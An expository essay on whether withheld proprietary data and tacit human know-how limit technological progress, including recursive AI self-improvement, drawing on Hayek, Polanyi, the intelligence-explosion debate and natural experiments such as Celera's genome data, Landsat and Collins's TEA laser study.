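# Proprietary data and human knowledge as bottlenecks on technological progress

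## The claim and the ideas behind it

Technological progress draws on useful knowledge, some of which never reaches the public. Some of it sits in company databases, and some exists only in the heads and habits of skilled people. In a computer chip factory, for example, sensors log temperatures, pressures and gas flows for every silicon wafer, and the company's databases link those logs to the chips that later fail a test. The engineers know which machine drifts after a cleaning and which alarm can be ignored on a humid day. None of this appears in a journal or a patent. A rival firm, a university laboratory or an AI system could read every public document on chipmaking and would still have to rediscover it.

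People who call such knowledge a bottleneck on progress usually claim that much useful information is not public, that lack of access to it slows research and invention today, and that this would also slow an AI system far more capable than any person. These claims can be true or false separately. A great deal of information could be private and yet slow nobody down, if the firms that hold it are the only ones with a use for it. Secrecy could delay today's researchers by years and still hardly slow a very capable AI, which might work out the missing facts from public ones, run its own experiments or pay for access. If research today waits mostly on scarce expert labour, withheld data may slow it only a little now but a great deal once AI makes that labour plentiful.

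### What people withhold, and in what form

Proprietary data is recorded information that its owner keeps from others by secrecy, contract or law. Examples include a factory's sensor logs and a drug company's files on failed compounds. The records already exist and copying them takes minutes, so the obstacle is the owner's refusal to share them.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully put into words. Passing it on can take a long time even when its holder agrees to share it. An engineer who is happy to share her feel for an unpredictable machine may need a colleague beside her for months before he has it too. The definition covers both knowledge that nobody has recorded yet and knowledge that is hard to express at all. A technician who has never noted down which valve sticks could easily do so, but he may be unable to say how he hears that a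 pump is about to fail.

Codification means turning what someone knows into a record, rule or trained model that others can copy. The definition includes trained models because they can reproduce skills that nobody has managed to state as rules. Codification does not by itself make knowledge public. A factory that records its technicians' know-how turns tacit knowledge into proprietary data, which outsiders still can't access.

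Data and ideas are also non-rival, meaning that many people can use them at once without using them up. A wafer or an hour of an engineer's time is rival, because one firm's use of it leaves less for others. Withholding data and ideas therefore looks wasteful. If five firms each spend a year learning that a certain cleaning gas corrodes a seal, four of those years add nothing to what the world knows. Non-rivalry is also why codification matters so much. A skill in one engineer's head is available only where and when she works, whereas *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes codified knowledge as something a firm can store centrally and copy at negligible cost.

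A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits output even when the other inputs become plentiful. Suppose a research project takes twelve weeks, ten for analysis and two waiting for a company to release its data. An AI that did the analysis instantly would cut the project to two weeks, a sixfold gain that no further improvement in its analysis could increase. But this limit holds only if the project needs the company's data, and the wait disappears if the AI can simulate the process instead. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, the scarce input caps output no matter how plentiful the other inputs are.

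### Hayek, Polanyi and the expert systems

Economists were arguing about dispersed knowledge long before anyone thought of it as a problem for machines. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against the idea that a single authority with enough information could direct a whole economy, because that information "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". He granted that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but said they would lack knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include a shipper who makes a living from the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities, and somebody who has noticed a machine standing idle. He argued that such knowledge still matters after engineers have built the plant. Managers with the same technical facilities produce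 at widely different costs, because keeping costs down takes constant small adjustments.

Hayek also explained why a planner could not simply ask for reports. Statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. His solution was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without learning whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal. Prices thus let people benefit from knowledge they don't have, so dispersed knowledge need not go to waste. But this argument applies only in part to research, because a price reflects scarcity and not method, and a researcher can't learn why a wafer failed from the price of the chip.

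Whether knowledge stays dispersed depends partly on the means of recording it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider a café chain in which a local manager has learned her neighbourhood's tastes and the store has no value without that knowledge. As long as only she can hold it, the business does better if she also owns the store and its ovens, because her effort then raises what she could earn on her own if talks with headquarters failed. Once AI can codify what she knows, headquarters can hold both the knowledge and the store, and the gains from coordinating many stores favour central control. Their real-world example is Walmart, whose detailed checkout data can give a distant executive a better view of stock and customers than a local shopkeeper has. The example is persuasive for anything a till records, but less persuasive for circumstances that no instrument logs. Many of Hayek's facts are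 also true only for a moment, so a planner would need to collect them continuously.

Hayek's shipper could describe his half-empty steamer, but Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, wrote *Tacit Knowing* (1962) about knowledge that is hard to describe. A cyclist keeps her balance through a complex pattern of muscular acts, even if she has no idea what they are or has the wrong idea. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person attends to the whole performance and only relies on its parts, and she cannot attend to a part and rely on it at the same time. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

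Recognition works in the same way, according to Polanyi. The British police of his day had a slide file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside. Polanyi found experimental support in work by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables in brief flashes and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shock but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones brought it on.

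People do teach these skills, but Polanyi argued that instruction leaves a gap the pupil has to close by an intelligent effort, and that a pupil who closes it has discovered something the teacher could not say. He conceded that the gap can shrink. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and in a related experiment some subjects worked out what caused the shocks and deliberately avoided it.

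Polanyi's argument is about knowledge that people cannot put into words, but a machine that learns from examples does not need to be told the rule. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to AI systems that match or exceed people at vision and language tasks, and to others that learn the habits of skilled workers from transcripts of their work. Machines have since learned to recognise faces and spoken words, two of the cases Polanyi used. His point still holds in that somebody has to supply the examples.

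Expert systems, the leading commercial form of AI in the 1980s, were programs that applied a long list of if-then rules. Their builders got the rules by interviewing specialists. An expert system for the chip factory might have contained the rule that if pressure drifts within a day of a cleaning, the operator should wait before stopping the line. Specialists found such rules hard to state, and every rule had exceptions that required more rules. Researchers called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

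Saba's *Did We Just Replace the ‘Knowledge Bottleneck’ With a ‘Data Bottleneck’?* recounts how the endless demand for hand-written rules helped to push the field towards learning from data in the early 1990s. He doubted that the change had brought any net gain, since data scientists were by then spending more than half their time preparing data, and by some estimates almost 80%. That doubt has not held up, but he was right that one bottleneck had replaced another. Learning from examples doesn't need an expert who can explain her work, but it does need recorded examples of that work, and in the chip factory the company owns those records.

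### The intelligence explosion

The claim is about very capable AI, and the usual account of how AI might become so capable comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now covers any period in which progress in AI becomes very fast because AI systems are improving AI.

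Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, sets out the standard contrast between two ways the intelligence *I* of AI systems could grow over time *t*. While human engineers improve the systems at a constant pace, d*I*/d*t* = *c*, and intelligence grows linearly. Once the systems do this work themselves, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and it grows exponentially. Exponential growth can still be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubles every two years.

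Faster growth requires that each gain also make the next one easier. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set the terms of much later debate, wrote the rate of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If the effort rises in proportion to *I* while recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*², and the curve reaches infinity in finite time. Thorstad reports that in one of Bostrom's illustrative curves of this kind, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months. A large store of unread material would lower recalcitrance, since the system could improve just by reading, while a need for facts that the system cannot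 get by thinking would raise it.

Thorstad holds that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher François Chollet making a similar point, that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts start to act as bottlenecks. Both are right that an indispensable input that stays fixed will eventually limit progress, however fast the other inputs grow. But the twelve-week project got six times faster before it hit its limit, and a sixfold speedup across all research would be dramatic. How soon a bottleneck limits progress, and whether the AI can find a substitute for the scarce input, matter as much as whether a bottleneck exists.

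How much these bottlenecks matter also depends on the scope of the explosion. A software intelligence explosion is driven by better algorithms and training methods on a roughly fixed stock of computers. It needs no new chip factories and could in principle happen inside a single AI company, which already owns the records of its own experiments. An explosion that has to run through manufacturing or medicine would require many kinds of craft knowledge and data held by many owners.

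### Would a machine that could read soon know enough?

Bostrom thought that a machine might make large, sudden gains in ability by reading what people have already written. He distinguished a system's algorithms from its content, meaning the facts and skills it has stored. He imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old child but at a computer's speed. Such a machine could master the Library of Congress in weeks. It would then know more than any human and think much faster, although nobody had improved its basic design. The argument assumes that the knowledge that separates a clever novice from a superhuman expert is mostly written down.

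Tomasik replied that humanity as a whole is already a kind of superintelligence, and that it has already read most of the Internet, because it wrote it. Thorstad makes a similar point about the Library of Congress, whose contents are already part of humanity's stock of knowledge, which has brought only limited progress. Tomasik also argued that reading ability would develop gradually. Before a machine could read like a ten-year-old, another would read like a six-year-old, and its owners would have strong commercial reasons to have it read the Internet immediately. By the time a system reached human level, it would have read the easy material long before. Members of an online reading group raised the same difficulty in *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*. One of them suggested in Bostrom's defence that lesser systems might be unable to read until some algorithm suddenly worked,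 but admitted that this sudden jump would then need an explanation.

Tomasik has turned out to be right about timing. Developers trained language models on huge quantities of web text while the models still read poorly, and the models learned to read well partly through that training. His point about humanity as a reader is weaker, and Hayek shows why. Humanity has read the Internet only in the sense that somebody has read each page. No one person knows it all, and a chemist may never come across the result in metallurgy that would solve her problem. A single system trained on both literatures might connect the two, so there may be something to gain from public text even though humanity collectively "knows" it already. But the system can't learn about the humid-day alarm in the chip factory from public text, because nobody wrote that down.

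The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection, which concerns learning more than reading. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, he wrote that to get much better at learning, a project would have to become "much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning". On this view, no general faculty exists that would improve all the others if it were improved. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 debate in which Hanson tested the idea on a historical case. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough for runaway improvement, his team should have achieved it. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools also need thousands of small insights,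 which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist on the other side of that debate, thought the case left out the decisive factor, which was how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself again. Engelbart's tools made his engineers somewhat more productive, but they did not produce better engineers. An AI that redesigns itself would produce a better engineer, so a human team's failure is weak evidence about what such an AI could do. The reply counts against Hanson's analogy, but it does not explain where the thousands of small insights would come from if they arise only through use on other people's premises.

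Hanson assumes that useful knowledge is mostly detail, spread over many fields and people, and that learners acquire it piece by piece. *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) returns to this point with the example of a machine that reasons very fast but lacks the specific knowledge its task requires. Hanson's forecasts have fared poorly. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he placed human-level AI at least a century away. The claim about hundreds of kinds of learning also looks weaker now that developers use much the same training methods for law, chemistry and programming. But sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill, is different from data coverage, or whether the training data include that skill at all. Hanson's view that knowledge is scattered still holds for coverage, because a general method can raise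 sample efficiency in every field at once but cannot supply data on a process that only one company has recorded.

By December 2026, AI agents could often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Both fields have a large public record, and AI can check much of its own work in them. Success there is therefore better evidence of how well AI learns than of how well it would do in fields where the record is private.

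## How withholding data slows research

Since data are non-rival, any limit on who may use them forgoes some benefit. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that if information costs nothing to send, it is best given to everyone for free. Any price excludes someone who would benefit. If a university group would gain $20,000 from the chip company's wafer records and the company charges $100,000, the group goes without, and society loses the $20,000 benefit without saving anything.

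Secrecy also makes rivals repeat each other's work, especially their failures. A competitor can buy a successful product and take it apart, but a failed experiment leaves no product to study. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may notice what the first one missed. Arrow thought that research should begin with many different approaches and drop the weaker ones as results come in. But that works only if each team knows the others' results, so he held that prices are not a full substitute for sharing the details of research.

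When owners withhold data, nobody attempts some of the inventions it would have led to, and this loss is the hardest to see. Arrow gives the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Engineers can use that fact directly, and another inventor might test chemically related metals. Nobody knows in advance what those further tests would be worth, so inventors tend to undervalue them, and even a modest price for the original result can deter inventors from trying. The owner could run the tests itself, but only if its own staff think of them.

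### Why the owner does not simply sell

If outsiders would gain more from the records than the company would lose by sharing them, both sides could profit from a sale. Arrow explained why such a sale often falls through. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he no longer needs to pay. Suppose the chip company offers to tell a rival why wafers fail in August. The rival first wants to know whether it has already ruled out that cause. The company can answer only by revealing that the cause is humidity, which gives the rival the information without payment.

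A buyer can instead offer what similar information is worth on average, as Arrow suggested, but then the owner of unusually good data gets an ordinary offer and may prefer to keep the data. A customer can also copy the file and undercut the seller, so an owner without legal protection may have to profit from the information by using it rather than selling it, even when others could use it better. Arrow did not think that law could remove this problem entirely, because products reveal something about how they were made and employees take what they know to their next job.

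Arrow's problem is probably milder for a large database than for a single idea. The chip company can show a buyer a hundred records out of ten million and give away very little. The sample proves the records exist and are tidy, but may not show whether the rest include the rare fault the buyer cares about.

A company that wants to license data sometimes has to reveal its own idea to the data's owner. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, considers a hypothetical case in which the drug company Pfizer thinks of a diagnostic test based on a gene in the database of Celera, a private genome company. To negotiate a licence, Pfizer would have to describe the test, and Celera, which developed products of its own, could copy it. If Pfizer built the test before negotiating, it would already have spent its money and would be in a weak position to bargain. In theory the two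 companies should agree terms before Pfizer invests, but Williams cites evidence that only 23% of licensing agreements in chemicals and pharmaceuticals came that early.

Patents ease the problem, because an inventor with a patent can publish the idea and still charge for its use. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the US patent office to publish applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* finds that licensing deals in the biomedical industry came about ten months sooner, on average, after the change. But nobody can patent a table of temperatures and pressures. The owner of such a table has to rely on secrecy and contracts, and still faces Arrow's problem in full.

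### What happened when data became easier to get

Economists estimate how much innovation is lost when data is withheld by studying natural experiments, in which an accident or a rule change makes some information available while similar information stays out of reach. The sequencing of the human genome produced one of the best examples. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post their results online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, set out in 1998 to sequence the genome faster and stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft. By 2003 the public project had covered every gene in that draft. In the meantime, Celera controlled the data on 1,682 of the 27,882 genes now known.

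Celera's terms were fairly generous to academics. Anyone could look at the data for free, and scientists could use them for non-commercial research and publish the results. But nobody could pass the data on, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory. The customers knew that the same data would be free within two years, but Craig Venter, who led Celera, said they "didn't want to wait for it."

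Williams compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that first became public in 2001. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. By 2009, laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Celera's terms do not explain all of these gaps, because the public project had sequenced some genes first because they were known to be medically important. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had already written about each gene, the gap in papers fell from 0.88 per gene to about 0.3, and the gap in tests fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

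Williams followed the same genes over time. While Celera controlled a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers on it each year, against an average of 0.24 for all genes. She also compared the Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with those it reached in 2003, which had looked equally promising beforehand. Scientists were soon publishing similar numbers of papers on the two groups each year. But for the genes that Celera had controlled for an extra year, knowledge of their links to diseases and other traits stayed about a year behind until the data end in 2009. Overall, Williams estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

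That is a large effect for data that academics could read free of charge. Williams suggests that uncertainty about the terms was partly to blame. One scientist told Williams she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. The free licence was also not enough for the many academics who hoped to start companies.

Williams accepts that Celera might never have sequenced anything without the prospect of selling the results. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved its target to 2003 after Celera appeared, a change many observers credited to the competition. If Celera brought the whole genome forward by two years, the benefit to medicine may have outweighed the harm done by its terms. Williams took Celera's work as given and measured only that harm. Her evidence suggests that a government might have done better to pay Celera a lump sum and publish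 the genes at once.

NASA's Landsat satellites, which have photographed the Earth since 1972, offer an even closer parallel to proprietary data. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and forbade customers to share them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images. The images had existed all along. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, calculate that an average study of environmental change needed at least six images, which cost $26,400 before the 1995 change and $15,000 after it, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

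The number of papers using Landsat stopped growing in the commercial years and rose quickly after 1995, while papers in earth and environmental science as a whole did not follow this pattern. Nagaraj and colleagues divided the Earth's land into blocks the size of one image. They compared blocks that had many good images in the archive in 1985 with blocks that had few, where easier access should matter less. They found that publications per block tripled relative to the poorly covered blocks, and that the chance of any publication on a block in a given year rose by about half. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited most. Newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes.

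These effects are much larger than those Williams found. One likely reason is that the ban on sharing forced every team to buy its own copy of the Landsat data, whereas any academic could read Celera's data. Scientists with small research budgets also could not afford any Landsat data.

Companies with money at stake might cope with missing data better than scientists do, by collecting it themselves. Gold exploration is a good test of this, because mining companies already commissioned aerial surveys and often kept the results secret. *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015) relies on the fact that Landsat mapped some parts of the world years later than others, because tape recorders on the early satellites wore out and clouds spoiled many pictures. The study divides the land into 9,493 blocks and compares major gold discoveries from 1950 to 1990 in blocks that already had usable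 images with those in blocks that did not.

In an average year, companies reported a discovery in 0.19% of blocks. A Landsat map raised a block's chance of a discovery by about 0.15 to 0.16 percentage points, nearly doubling it. The increase appeared about seven years after the first clear image, which is a reasonable delay for finding gold. As a check, Nagaraj used the usual cloudiness of each block to predict when it would get a clear image. This gave an effect more than six times as large, which he acknowledged might be due to a fault in the method, so the evidence that maps helped is stronger than the evidence on how much they helped.

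Small exploration companies gained the most in proportion. Their share of discoveries rose from about one in ten before Landsat to about one in four in the mapped blocks. Large companies could afford their own expensive surveys, whereas a Landsat image cost between $10 and $50 when the programme began. The late blocks lacked data because nobody had collected it, not because anyone withheld it. But a small company that can't see its rival's survey has the same problem as one exploring an unsurveyed region.

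### Keeping inventions secret

Another natural experiment involved withholding ideas instead of data. From 1940 to 1945 the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications it considered important to the war. The inventors could not disclose their inventions or file for patents abroad, and they had to wait for their US patents. The office lifted the orders together at the end of the war, so an application from 1940 could spend five years in secret while one from 1945 spent only months. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), from a Washington think tank, cites work by the economist Daniel Gross showing that the secret patents from 1945 received 15% more citations than those from 1940. Secrecy may not explain all the difference, since the war also changed what people invented.

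In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross found that secrecy orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but that firms subject to many orders moved their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. The shift supports the argument for exclusivity, because a secrecy order takes away the inventor's reward as well as the public's access, and firms left the fields where they could not count on a reward. It is less informative about companies that keep secrets by choice, since they expect to profit from them.

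The 1999 patent law offers a better test of disclosure alone, because inventors still got their patents. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the law made US inventions public about a year and a half earlier. They compared US patents with their European "twins", which the law did not affect. After the change, the US patents received more citations, and sooner. Overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between distantly related ones, and applicants abandoned fewer applications.

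Secrecy can lead inventors to repeat each other's work. An inventor who can see that a rival has already filed for nearly the same thing can drop the project early or switch to one that builds on the rival's idea. Hegde and colleagues studied a law that required earlier disclosure of patent applications. They found that companies more exposed to slow patent grants, for which the law should have mattered most, increased their research and development spending by 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay. However, these companies still had patent protection, which a company that had to publish its databases would not have.

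### Ideas that everyone can read but not everyone may use

Researchers can also know how a useful invention works but lack permission to use it. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two technologies for genetically engineered mice: Cre-lox, which scientists use to alter genes in chosen tissues, and OncoMouse, which covers mice prone to cancer. Late in the decade, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, reached agreements with DuPont that made the mice easier for academics to obtain and use. According to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*, DuPont could still profit from commercial applications.

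*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that followed from papers on these mice with research that followed from papers on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Williams reports that an earlier version of the study found a 20 to 40% increase in citations. The agreements brought in new researchers and widened the range of research. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, which suggests that the agreements did not weaken academics' incentive to make them. But academics usually make mice to publish papers, and a company that makes its money by licensing mice might respond differently.

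In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced the Bell telephone company to license all its existing patents for free. Engineers could already read the patents, so the settlement changed only who could use them. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that inventions building on Bell's patents increased by 17%, mostly because of young and small companies. The later published version compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners and found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell was both the dominant supplier and the main customer for equipment, so a free licence was probably of little use to a newcomer with nobody to sell to.

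An engineer could read a Bell patent and learn from it or try to invent around it. An outsider who can't see a database is worse off, so the mice and the Bell patents are weak evidence about secret data. They are better evidence about what happens after a sale, when a contract limits what the buyer may do with the data.

### Who should own the data

Arrow saw that exclusivity both pays for information and keeps people from using it. An inventor profits by controlling an invention, and the more complete the control, the less use others make of it. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, turned the owner's side of this choice into a model. In a simplified version, each of *N* identical firms produces output *Y* from labour *L* and data *D*:

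*Y* = *D*^η × *L*

Here η is a number between zero and one that measures how much data matter. Each sale generates new data. A firm uses a share *x* of its own data and lets other firms use a share *s*. Since every firm does the same, each one has

*D* = [α*x* + (1 − α)*sN*] × *Y*

where α is the weight of a firm's own data relative to data from others. The number of firms multiplies only the shared data, because data are non-rival. Putting the two equations together gives

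*Y* = [α*x* + (1 − α)*sN*]^(η/(1 − η)) × *L*^(1/(1 − η))

Suppose there are 100 firms, α is one half, η is 0.1 and each firm uses all its own data. The bracket equals 0.5 if nobody shares and 50.5 if everybody shares everything. With full sharing, each firm has 101 times as much data per unit of output and produces about 1.67 times as much with the same workers. This is only an illustration, but it shows that sharing can be very valuable even when output rises far less than the amount of data.

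Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may still hoard their data for fear of creative destruction, in which a rival uses the data to take over the market. Let *V* be the value of the firm and δ(*s*) the yearly chance of losing it, which rises as the firm shares more. Sharing slightly more data brings in some revenue *R*, but it also adds to the expected loss. The firm stops sharing where

*R* = δ′(*s*) × *V*

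with δ′(*s*) as the extra risk from sharing slightly more. The right-hand side is a real cost to the owner but mostly not to society, because the customers still have a supplier after the rival takes over. Firms therefore share too little. If consumers owned the data instead, they would have no market position to defend. Jones and Tonetti find that consumers would sell their data to many firms, holding back only for the sake of privacy, and that the result would be close to the best possible.

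This conclusion depends on where the data come from. Jones and Tonetti mention the driving data that Tesla and Waymo use to train their self-driving software. Cars produce these data as a by-product, so much of them would exist no matter who owned them. But a genome sequence or a geological survey exists only because somebody decided to pay for it. Suppose a survey costs *F* and is worth *v* to each of *N* firms. It is worth doing if *Nv* exceeds *F*. But if the firm that pays must give the results away, it gains only *v*, and it will not pay if *v* is less than *F*. If it can keep the results, it may earn enough from them to go ahead, but then most of the other firms go without. The US government avoided this dilemma with Landsat, which initially cost about $125 million, by paying for the satellites itself and distributing the images cheaply.

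A commentary from the Center for Growth and Opportunity objects that the case for consumer ownership depends on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The objection has some merit, because although copying a geological survey leaves the file intact, the survey is worth much less to its owner once ten competitors know where the gold is. Data can be non-rival in use and still lose most of their commercial value when others have them, so a firm may refuse to share even records that cost it nothing to collect.

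### The loss across the whole economy

The 20 to 30% loss on Celera's genes can't be applied to research in general, because some scientists may have switched to other genes. Suppose that two genes would each have attracted ten papers, and restrictions on one lead scientists to write two of its papers about the other instead. The restricted gene then has eight papers to the open gene's twelve, a gap of a third, but the total is still twenty. The actual loss comes from scientists working on their second choice, and it could be small or large. Williams raises this problem and cites surveys in which restricted access seemed to change which projects biomedical researchers chose.

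The scarcer researchers are, the more of the measured loss may be work that only moved from the restricted gene to the unrestricted one. A laboratory with one free scientist has to choose between the two genes. If AI made research labour plentiful, the laboratory could study both, and restricting one would no longer push work towards the other. A gap in research between them would then be much closer to a net loss. But plentiful labour would also make it easier to collect the missing data again.

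The comparisons can also understate the loss. A discovery about a Celera gene might have helped scientists working on other genes, in which case Celera's terms held back research on both groups of genes, and comparing the two misses part of the damage. Most of these studies count papers, patents or citations, which vary enormously in value. The gold study measures something people can sell, but a company might have found the same deposit ten years later without Landsat, so the benefit is partly from finding the gold sooner.

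Economists are also limited to studying information that eventually became public. Once Celera's gene data and the wartime inventions were released, researchers could count what others did with them. The records that companies guard most closely have never been released. They may be more valuable than anything in these studies, which would explain the secrecy, or they may be useless to anyone but the owner.

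Calculating the total loss would require knowing how much research depends on withheld data, how much faster that research would go with access, and how much data companies would stop collecting if they had to share it. The natural experiments give rough answers to the second question in a handful of fields. Nobody has measured the first, but the total depends on it. A 25% reduction in the output of affected research would lower total research output by 2.5% if a tenth of all research were affected, and by 12.5% if half were.

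## Why knowledge in people's heads spreads slowly

A company can't release its engineers' knowledge the way it can release a database, because other people have to learn it from the engineers. How long this takes, and whether a recording could speed it up, depend on why the knowledge hasn't been written down.

### Four kinds of unwritten knowledge

Sometimes nobody has written the knowledge down. An engineer in the chip factory may never have noted which alarm to ignore on a humid day, because no one asked her. Another may hide the same fact because it makes him hard to replace. The sociologist Harry Collins calls both cases relational tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he describes it as tacit "for no deep reason" and says people could make it explicit a bit at a time.

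The two cases still call for different remedies. Better notes would capture what the first engineer knows, but the second will keep his secret out of the notes as well. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes a prototype for the first case. Employees' AI assistants remember the reasoning behind past decisions and answer questions from colleagues' assistants. For example, Alice can learn, without speaking to Bob, how he solved the same login problem three months earlier. Sundaresan has not yet measured any benefit to a company, and expects such a memory to approximate only relational knowledge.

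Bodily skill, like that of Polanyi's cyclist, is harder to record. Collins calls it somatic tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, but he thinks people could in principle make it explicit, for example by building a machine that does the job. Instruments that log a technician's movements and grip force could therefore capture much more of her skill than an interview could.

Collins uses the term collective tacit knowledge for what people know only by taking part in a group's shared practice. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people expect of bread. Engineers in the chip factory likewise share a sense of how much risk justifies stopping the line. A recording could capture their past decisions, but it would go out of date as their standards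 changed. Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit with what we know now, though he allows that somebody may one day find one.

In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that a group knows anything beyond what its members know. If Turner is right, a full enough record of those interactions might contain everything there is to learn. Progress in AI gives this objection some support. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) wrote that people can pass on the ability to speak in acceptable sentences only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since acquired much of that ability from text, though engineers on a single production line have left no comparable record.

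The different kinds of knowledge usually occur together, and they feel alike to the learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who already knows. This makes it hard to tell from a case study which kind caused the difficulty.

### Learning to build a laser

Collins began by studying a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory built in 1968. It worked at atmospheric pressure, when other laboratories had not got beyond about half that. Passing an even electric discharge through the gas is hard at higher pressures because the current tends to jump across in an arc. The Canadians kept the laser secret for two years and announced it in early 1970 as the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

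Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, visited seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, and later interviewed the North American laboratories that had helped them. There was a considerable literature on the laser by then, and several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but he found nobody who had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned somebody with a working laser, or had taken on or exchanged staff. Of the twelve transfers Collins traced, four involved a person moving for an extended period. He also heard of two attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed.

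Scientists withheld some of the missing information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always gives enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. British university scientists worried that bigger laboratories would take their ideas and overtake them. They accepted visitors, but some answered only the questions that visitors thought to ask. A government defence laboratory shared its methods more freely than any other British laboratory. Collins thought this was because it was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them.

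Other details were missing because nobody realised they mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from there to the upper electrode too long for the laser to work. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams do not show how long a wire should be. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

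Written instructions also led people to waste effort on details that did not matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the machining impossibly difficult. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

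Even the experts did not fully understand their own lasers. One developer said he had four conflicting theories of how they worked. A British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

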